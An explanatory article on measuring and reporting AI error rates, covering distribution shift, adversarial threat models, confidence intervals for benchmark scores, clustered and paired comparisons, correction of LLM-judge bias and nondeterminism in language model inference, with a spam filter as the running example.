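# Reporting error rates and repeatability of AI predictions under adversarial and shifting conditions

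## What makes an AI prediction reliable, and under which conditions?

Many AI systems make predictions, such as a label for a photograph, a diagnosis for a scan, or the next step in a task. A system's error rate is the share of its predictions that are wrong, on a stated population of inputs and under stated conditions. Developers measure it by running the system on cases whose right answers they already know. For example, if a spam filter misclassifies 10 of 500 test messages, its measured error rate is 2%.

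*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. Reliability is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". (NIST is now revising the framework.) The wording is older than the current interest in AI, and also appears in the *reliability* (2015) entry of Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. A note there adds that the time interval may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the units are clear.

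For the mail filter, "as required" means the right label, and time is most naturally measured in messages. "Without failure" is a strict requirement. If 40 messages arrive a day and each has an independent 2% chance of a wrong label, the chance of a day with no errors is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The chance of a week with no errors is about 0.35%. The first parts of the definition therefore require only simple arithmetic, provided the error rate stays at 2%.

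Reliability depends on the "given conditions", which Electropedia says cover mode of operation, stress levels, environment and maintenance. For a pump, an engineer can write these down as a load and a range of temperatures. For a mail filter, the conditions are all the mail that reaches it, including who writes, in which languages, about what, and whether the senders are trying to get past it, and nobody can put all of that on a data sheet. Test sets are usually used instead, so NIST asks that accuracy figures always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. However, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which the Bureau of Indian Standards points to, defines the reliability of AI as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", without mentioning time or conditions.

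### Three error rates of one system

Write *f* for the filter, *x* for a message and *y* for its right label. Let *P* be the distribution behind the test set, meaning how often each kind of message turns up with each label. The symbol 𝟙[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 stands for an average. The error rate on data like the test data is then

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y].$$

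The developer's 2% is an estimate of this quantity and of nothing else. Once the filter is in use it meets messages from some other distribution *Q*, and its error rate there is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y].$$

The filter is the same and so is the formula; only the mail has changed. If somebody is also altering messages so that the filter fails, the quantity of interest is an average of worst cases:

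$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbb{1}[f(x')\neq y]\Big].$$

Here *A*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may use, all of which keep the correct label *y*. A message counts as an error if the filter misclassifies even one of these versions. Because *A*(*x*) normally includes *x* itself, the worst-case error rate can't be lower than the ordinary rate on the same distribution. The rate on shifted data, however, may be higher or lower than the test rate. Attackers don't limit themselves to mail that resembles the test set, so the relevant rate in practice may well be the worst-case rate over *Q*.

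Random sampling can estimate the first two rates, which are averages, but not the maximum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who searches for one could find it much sooner. Trying every permitted change would give the exact maximum, but there are usually far too many to try, so testers run the best attacks they have, which give only a lower bound. If those attacks fail, they may have been too weak to find an error that exists.

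### When the data shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, use the term more narrowly, for cases where the training and test distributions differ. In practice, the difference often arises after testing. NIST (2025), in its glossary for attacks on machine learning, describes out-of-distribution data as data from a different time than the training data, and possibly from different conditions or a different environment. By that description, most of the mail a filter processes is out of distribution because it arrives after the training data, though much of it may differ very little from that data.

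A joint distribution over messages *x* and labels *y* factors as either *P*(*x*)·*P*(*y*|*x*) or *P*(*y*)·*P*(*x*|*y*), and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, *P*(*x*), while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a company with an email filter trained on English mail might open an office in Portugal and start receiving Portuguese messages. The filter should still label an invoice as an invoice, but it was trained on few messages like those it now has to sort.

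Label shift is a change in how common each class is, *P*(*y*), while the examples within each class look the same as before. Suppose the 500 test messages held 100 spam and 400 wanted ones, and the filter missed 8 of the spam messages and blocked 2 of the wanted ones. Its error rate is 8% on spam, 0.5% on wanted mail and 2% overall. Before Christmas, spam rises from a fifth of all mail to half, but spammers use the same tricks. The overall error rate rises to 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 4.25%, more than double the measured 2%, although the error rate on each class hasn't changed. In a month with 5% spam, the overall rate would fall below 0.9%.

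Concept shift changes *P*(*y*|*x*), the relationship between an input and its correct label. Suppose a customer wants a shoe shop's newsletter in spring, cancels it in summer, and considers it spam by autumn. A filter that learned the spring rule perfectly would misclassify every issue sent in autumn, and more spring data would not help.

Real shifts rarely occur one at a time. The Portuguese office probably also receives a different proportion of spam, and its staff may define spam differently.

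### When someone wants the system to fail

An adversarial input is one that someone chose to make the system fail. NIST defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Much of the research on images narrows it further, to small changes. Typically, no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε, on the assumption that such a small change doesn't alter the image's true class. Spam needs a different rule, because the sender can rewrite half the message as long as it still sells the product.

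A threat model defines which changes count by specifying what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use, including the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a specific one; a spammer, for example, wants the filter to let spam through, not to block legitimate mail. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The capabilities NIST lists include altering inputs and controlling the training data or the model's source code. The worst-case formula above does not cover control over training data or source code, because it holds *f* fixed, and an attacker who tampers with the training data changes *f* itself. *Evaluating and Improving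 the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds limits on queries, computing power and time.

In one possible threat model for the mail filter, the sender wants spam delivered, knows what type of model the filter is but has no access to its parameters, may add up to five words to a message, and may send 200 trial messages to an account of their own. Testers play the part of this sender and get 42 of the 92 spam messages that the filter had caught past it. With the original 10 errors included, the error rate under attack is 52/500, or 10.4%. For spam alone it is 50%. The rate might be higher with 2,000 trial messages. The testers may also have missed some working combinations of five words, so the maximum in the formula is at least 10.4%.

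An attack success rate means very little without the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models or attack goals, because they measure different risks. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness with no threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also hold that a threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, though a replaceable secret, such as a key, may stay hidden. This is an old rule in cryptography, and it seems the right default here because a filter's design stays secret only until somebody works it out.

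### Repeating the test

So far each rate has come from a single test, and a second run might give a different result. The science of measurement describes the agreement between results as repeatability or reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's official vocabulary, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place stay the same and measurements are repeated within a short time. *Measurement reproducibility* is precision when such factors differ. JCGM adds that a specification should say, as far as is practical, which factors changed and which did not.

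Applied to AI, repeatability is the agreement between results when the same team retests the same system under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when something changes, such as the team, the test software or the training run.

Computing has used "reproducibility" in several other ways. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, at first used the word in a sense closer to the laboratory one, requiring a different team and a different set-up. It later swapped two of its terms. Since ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" means that another group got the result with the author's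 own materials, and "replicated" means that the group built everything afresh. The meaning of a "Results Reproduced" badge therefore depends on which version of the rules it was issued under. Usage is also inconsistent in other fields, and *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* notes that authors still use contradictory definitions or treat the two words as synonyms. Reports can avoid this ambiguity by following JCGM's practice of stating what changed.

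Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in repeatability. If two systems each attempt 100 tasks with 90% accuracy, System A might fail the same ten tasks every time, while System B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on each attempt. Testers can hardly tell them apart from a single run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that testers should run every task several times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes consistency one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety.

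Running each system five times shows the difference between them. System A gets the same 90 tasks right and the same ten wrong on every run, so it always scores exactly 90 and its results are perfectly repeatable, even where they are wrong. System B has a 0.9 probability of getting any given task right on each run, so its probability of getting that task right all five times is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Only about 59 of its tasks will be right on all five runs, and its total score will typically vary by about three tasks either way.

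Princeton University researchers prefer system A, which fails the same ten tasks every time, to system B, which fails unpredictably, because A's owner can identify those tasks and route them to a person. That seems right for a system that takes actions. If one attempt in ten sends a refund to the wrong customer, a second attempt does not recover the money. But if the system only answers questions, B may be easier to repair, because taking the majority answer from five runs can correct its random errors but not A's repeated ones. If B's errors are independent and each question has just two possible answers, this reduces its error rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

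### The rate and the single prediction

There are also two kinds of doubt about the filter's 2%, and reducing one may not reduce the other. The first is about the rate itself. Another 500 messages from the same source would probably not produce exactly 10 errors; if the true rate is 2%, 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. A confidence interval expresses this doubt as a range around the measured rate, and testing more messages narrows it.

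The second concerns the message that has just arrived. Suppose that all 10 errors fell among 50 promotional messages from shops, and none among the other 450. The average error rate is still 2%, but the rate for promotions is 20%, so the average is of little use to someone looking at a promotion in the spam folder. Testing on 50,000 messages would measure the overall rate very precisely, but the prediction for that promotion would remain about as doubtful as before. Detavernier and De Bock make the same point about medicine, where a patient cares less about a model's average performance than about whether its prediction holds in their own case.

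A single prediction can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself. Two messages with the same measured features may have different right labels, because of chance or because the features leave something out, so even an ideal classifier would get some of them wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the gap between what the classifier has learned and how the data really behave, for instance after training on too few examples. A classifier's own probabilities don't reliably capture both kinds. If a spam filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.9, we can infer a 0.1 chance of error only if the filter has learned the true distribution, which is uncertain.

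Detavernier and De Bock therefore also tried a robustness measure, which is how far the learned distribution could be wrong before the predicted class would change. They ranked test cases from least to most reliable by each measure, discarded them in that order, and tracked the accuracy on the remainder. Neither the uncertainty measure nor the robustness measure was consistently better across their data sets. A weighted mix of the two rankings was usually the best or close to it, though often by a small margin. On a breast-cancer data set, for example, the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates was 99.68% for the uncertainty measure, 99.61% for the robustness measure and 99.78% for the mix. These results are weak evidence about larger models, because they come from naive Bayes classifiers, which are among the simplest, on small tables of discrete data.

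## How precisely does a test measure an error rate?

The spam filter's 2% comes from 10 errors in 500 messages. If each message has the same independent chance *p* of getting the wrong label, the number of errors *k* among *n* messages follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k)=\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With *n* = 500 and *p* = 2%, the mean is 10 errors and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1−*p*)), or about 3.1 errors. Dividing that by 500 gives the standard error of the measured rate, about 0.63 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, an average over many independent cases varies from sample to sample roughly along a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Nobody knows the true *p*, so the simplest 95% confidence interval uses the measured rate *p̂* in its place:

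$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 2\% \pm 1.2\%,$$

or about 0.8% to 3.2%. To halve the width, the developer would need four times as many messages.

Many charts of AI test results show bars of one standard error each way, which readers can easily mistake for 95% intervals. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, as Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Arawjo also found bars with no clear label, and only one organisation, the AI testing group METR, that drew 95% intervals.

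### Few errors, or none

The simple interval takes its width from the measured rate, so a test that happens to contain few errors gives both a low rate and a narrow interval. If the filter's true rate is 2%, about 6.5% of 500-message tests will contain five errors or fewer, and each of those gives an interval that ends below 2%. Only 0.7% of tests will contain so many errors that the whole interval lies above 2%. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate about 93% of the time, and about 90% of its misses make the filter look better than it is.

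The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. At a true error rate of 0.2%, 37% of 500-message tests contain no errors, and the simple interval then runs from 0% to 0%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error from each candidate rate *p* instead of from the measured one. It keeps every *p* for which the measured rate lies within *z* = 1.96 standard errors:

$$(\hat p-p)^2\le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

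This is a quadratic inequality in *p*, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm\dfrac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For the filter, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, extending further above 2% than below it. If the true rate is 2%, intervals built this way contain it about 96% of the time.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly, without a bell-curve approximation. Its upper end is the error rate that gives a 2.5% chance of 10 or fewer errors, and its lower end is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of 10 or more. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is often wider than necessary. A Bayesian alternative treats all rates as equally plausible before the test. After *k* errors in *n* messages, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1+*k*, 1+*n*−*k*) distribution, and the interval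 is the middle 95% of it.

| Method | 10 errors in 500 | 1 error in 50 | 0 errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.8% to 3.2% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0% to 0.8% |
| Exact | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.1% to 3.6% | 0.5% to 10.4% | 0% to 0.7% |

For a test with no errors there is a shortcut, the rule of three. A filter with error rate *p* gets through *n* messages without an error with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

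$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 messages without an error, the developer can therefore claim a rate below about 0.6%. The exact interval in the table has a slightly higher upper limit because it allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the 3 to about 3.7. To claim at most one error in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 messages without an error. A claim of at most one in a million would take three million messages, and testers need other methods for rates that low.

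### Questions as a sample

The filter's messages were a sample from a stream of mail. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that many developers use to compare language models, and it's less obvious what those are a sample of. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of similar questions. The benchmark score then estimates the average score over that population, and the usual statistics apply.

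A language model may answer the same question rightly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller therefore splits the score on question *i* into *x*ᵢ, the model's average on that question over many attempts, and a random part with variance σᵢ². With *K* attempts per question, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}.$$

Making more attempts at each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half, but more attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it.

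Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to steady the score. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always misses one that it used to get right 40% of the time. In the evenly spread example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as for a single random attempt at each question, but further attempts no longer reduce it.

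All the formulas so far need independent questions. Suppose the filter's ten errors were all issues of one shop's newsletter, while the other 490 messages came from separate senders. The filter has then really failed once, on one newsletter. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group *c* before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^{2}}.$$

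Here *s* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and *s̄* is the measured rate. In the newsletter case the standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.96 points. Miller found a similar increase in real data from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

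*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much clustering can reduce a test's precision. It used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school maths problems with many variants of each template. Qiu had a small maths model answer the problems, then drew 1,000 samples of 100 problems. When every problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The simple interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

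Resampling whole templates, which does the same job as clustered standard errors, brought coverage on the ten-template samples only up to 85%, because ten templates carry little information about how much templates differ. Qiu therefore took that information from elsewhere. If ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source, and each source supplies *m* problems, the standard error should grow by a factor of about

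$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

A trial on other questions gave ρ = 0.74, so with ten variants per template the intervals widen by a factor of 2.77. Widening them this way brought coverage back to 93–98% on the clustered samples.

The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. The typical ρ was about 0.03. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 random tasks. Qiu could predict the typical increase to within 3% from the public results of ten earlier systems, so a team can often plan for clustering before running any tests.

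### Comparing two systems

Suppose a rival filter makes 18 errors on the same 500 messages, a rate of 3.6%. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.04 points. The interval for the difference of 1.6 points runs from −0.4 to 3.6, so the filters might be equally good.

But this ignores which messages each filter got wrong. Say both filters got the same nine messages wrong, the first alone got one more wrong, and the rival alone got another nine wrong. The nine shared errors cancel when we compare the filters message by message, and the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.63 points. The interval becomes 0.4 to 2.8, which excludes zero. The standard error falls further when the two systems tend to get the same cases wrong. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it needs no new data, only the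 results for each question.

Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show the danger of comparing bare scores. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and by 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on a mathematics benchmark. Someone counting wins would choose Dreadnought, even though only Galleon's lead in mathematics, measured on 5,000 questions, is statistically significant. The paired intervals for Dreadnought's two leads include zero; the coding benchmark has only 164 questions, and MGSM's questions are clustered.

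The same reasoning gives the size of test that a comparison needs:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

In this formula, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores. The σ² terms are each model's random variation, and their effect shrinks with more attempts per question (*K*). For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. With ω² = 1/9 and no random variation, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. With 198 questions and noisy models, the smallest gap a team could detect is about 13 points with one attempt per question and about 7.5 points with ten.

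### Benchmarks with few questions

Many newer benchmarks are far smaller than that, because expert questions and long tasks are expensive to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT) to calculate confidence intervals for these small benchmarks. On a real 20-question test of tool use, such intervals extended below 0% or above 100% for some models and had zero width for others.

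To see how often such intervals fail, they simulated tests with 100 known true accuracies, drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much the average moves, also produced intervals that were too narrow. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained the true accuracy about as often as intended, even in the smallest tests.

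Accurate intervals were harder to get for clustered and paired data. With few questions, clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included a term for the clusters had the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. However, they generated the clustered and paired data from the same statistical models that their Bayesian methods assume, which partly explains the good results. When they changed the spread of true accuracies but kept the method the same, Bayesian coverage got worse in some cases but was generally still at least as good as the simple interval's.

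*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared more methods on tests of up to about 100 items, using simulated data and random subsets of real benchmark results. The Wilson interval again did best for a single error rate. For paired right-or-wrong results, Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary case to each of the two kinds of disagreement before computing the difference. For the two mail filters, this interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 points. The Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which got worse beyond about 125 questions. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident almost everywhere.

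Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the title *Don't Use the CLT* implies. Miller wants at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But when error rates are low, the number of errors matters more than the number of questions. The simple interval is unreliable for the mail filter even at 500 messages, because only about ten are errors. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there seems little reason to use the simple one for a single error rate, whatever the size of the test.

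### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Some people who run a benchmark want to know only the error rate on its own items, not on the super-population those items represent. If the mail filter always gives the same label to the same message, its error rate on those 500 messages is 2%, with no uncertainty. The interval from 1.1% to 3.6% estimates the error rate on other mail of the same kind.

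*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST report AI 800-3) names these two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that might have been in it. Only variation between attempts contributes to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, so the usual formula, which also includes variation between questions, gives intervals that are too wide. Both kinds of variation contribute to the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak.

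The report's main proposal is to analyse results with a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that other fields have long used. In a simple version, system *m* has an ability *a*ₘ, question *i* has a difficulty *d*ᵢ, and together they set the chance *p*ₘᵢ of a right answer:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=a_m-d_i,\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

The difficulties follow a bell curve whose variance, τ², measures the variation between questions. Given *p*ₘᵢ, each attempt is an independent draw, which accounts for the variation from run to run. Fitting many systems at once helps because every system's results help estimate how hard each question is.

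Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to plain averages. Its intervals were the narrowest, followed by those from averaging several attempts per question and then those from the simple formula.

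The fitted model also showed that chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond for these systems, and that a question's difficulty for them had little to do with the level its writer had given it. A set of the systems averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, but their results varied in different ways. On the task about reading small tables, results differed a lot between questions but were fairly steady from run to run. On the task about judging logical arguments, results differed less between questions and more between runs of the same question. The two systems from the previous section that each got 90 of 100 tasks right are extreme cases of this, since all of A's variation is between tasks and all of B's is between runs.

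NIST claims these gains only for models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions roughly match the data. Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy questions and 10 that no system ever gets right, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. The difficulties then form two clumps, and a bell curve fitted to them puts many of the imagined new questions in the middle, where there are no real ones. The estimate of generalized accuracy may then be off, and the width of the interval would not show it, because the interval is narrow partly due to the same assumption. Leaving clusters out of the model repeats the newsletter mistake, and a single scale of difficulty does not fit the data if one system has had special training in chemistry, so that questions that are hard for the others are easy for it.

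Analysts can check some of this by looking at the fitted difficulties and comparing the model's estimate with the plain average, but a good fit isn't conclusive. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qiu treated every combination of subject and difficulty level as if it were a common source. The clustering formula predicted that drawing problems from only 12 of these 35 groups would raise the standard deviation by a factor of 3.1, and the measured factor was 2.9. The match was not strong evidence of shared sources, because the mix of subjects and levels changed from draw to draw. Once Qiu fixed the mix, even the simple interval had 99% coverage.

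### When the marking is wrong

An interval describes sampling error, and all of the methods above take the marking as correct. Suppose instead that a share *k* of the labels in the filter's answer key are wrong, independently of the filter's own errors. A filter with true error rate *e* then has a measured rate of

$$e(1-k)+(1-e)k.$$

If *e* and *k* are both 2%, the measured rate is about 3.9%. A perfect filter would score 2%, which is what the developer observed, so with a key of that quality the developer can't tell from the test whether the filter makes any errors. Testing more messages would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The same key would hardly change a measured error rate of 40%, but as systems improve, a growing share of their measured errors comes from mistakes in the key. The mixed model can help find these mistakes, because if a question looks extremely hard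 for every system, the key's answer may be wrong and is worth rechecking.

The answer key for software tasks is often a set of automatic tests, which can reject correct solutions without also accepting wrong ones. If the tests for 5% of the tasks reject every correct solution, a system with a true error rate of 3% will appear to have an error rate of about 7.9%.

Many answers, such as essays or advice, have no key, and developers often use another language model as a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average accept a share

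$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

of the answers. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a system that is wrong half the time appears to have an error rate of 40%, and a system that is wrong 10% of the time appears to have one of 16%. The judge flatters the weak system and penalises the strong one, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Only at an accuracy of 75% do the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

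Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If the judge accepts 84% of a system's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.9, an error rate of 10%.

In practice nobody knows *q*₀ and *q*₁, so people have to mark a sample of answers to estimate them. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this extra uncertainty. Suppose the judge marked 1,000 answers, and people marked 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to check it, with the results above. The judge's raw score gives an error rate of 16%, with a simple interval from about 14% to 18%, which doesn't contain the corrected 10%. Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0% to about 19%. About 85% of the variance in the corrected score comes from the human-marked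 sample, so having the judge mark another 10,000 answers would barely narrow the interval. Most of that 85% comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity, because most of the system's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues' method therefore starts with a small pilot sample, then assigns the remaining human marking to whichever type of answer will narrow the interval most.

The denominator of the correction, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that a low *J* magnifies any mistake in the correction, particularly when developers check the judge on one model's answers and reuse the result for another. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate, but the second model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is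 0.5 for that model instead of 0.7. The raw scores are 72% and 78%. Correcting both with the first model's figures gives 70% and 80%, which widens a false gap of 6 points to 10.

Fiedler found large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one of the study's two subjects, a shared correction put the wrong model confidently ahead.

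An alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the accuracy in the human-marked sample and adds a weighted difference between the judge's acceptance rate on the whole test and its rate on that sample. When the judge is poor, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the accuracy in the human-marked sample. In Fiedler's simulations, this method's coverage stayed near 95% where the shared correction failed. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if the human-marked answers differ in kind from the tested ones. They say their own method remains unbiased as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets of answers. Having people mark a random sample of each tested model's own answers is safest, because it meets the conditions of both methods.

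Researchers often skip correction because their judge agrees well with people, but Arawjo found that this agreement offers little protection. In simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a false difference between two systems was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. A judge can agree with people on nearly every answer and still slightly favour, for example, longer ones, and over thousands of answers that bias is enough to produce a statistically significant result. Prediction-powered correction brought the false alarm rate back to about the intended 5%, provided that the human-marked sample was random. With this correction, when the squared correlation between judge and human marks is 0.4, adding the judge helps about as much as having 50% more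 human marks. Below 0.2, Arawjo advises against using the judge at all.

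## Why can the same test give different results when it is repeated?

If a developer runs a simple spam filter twice on the same 500 messages, it should make the same 10 errors both times. Language models are less consistent, and their results can vary more if the developer retrains the model, changes the test software or has another team run the test. Testers measure the effect of each change by making one at a time.

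### The same input to the same model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. When the temperature setting is above zero, the software picks at random, so two runs usually differ. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a tester who fixes the seed should get the same picks again. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so no randomness should remain.

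In practice, a model's answers can still vary at temperature zero. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at that setting (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

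The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The same three numbers can therefore have different sums, depending on the order in which the machine adds them. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits, and each of their outputs depends on sums of thousands of terms.

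The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can work through whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum across the cores and adds up the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. The operating conditions, in the metrological sense, may therefore differ between two runs even when a tester sends the same prompt.

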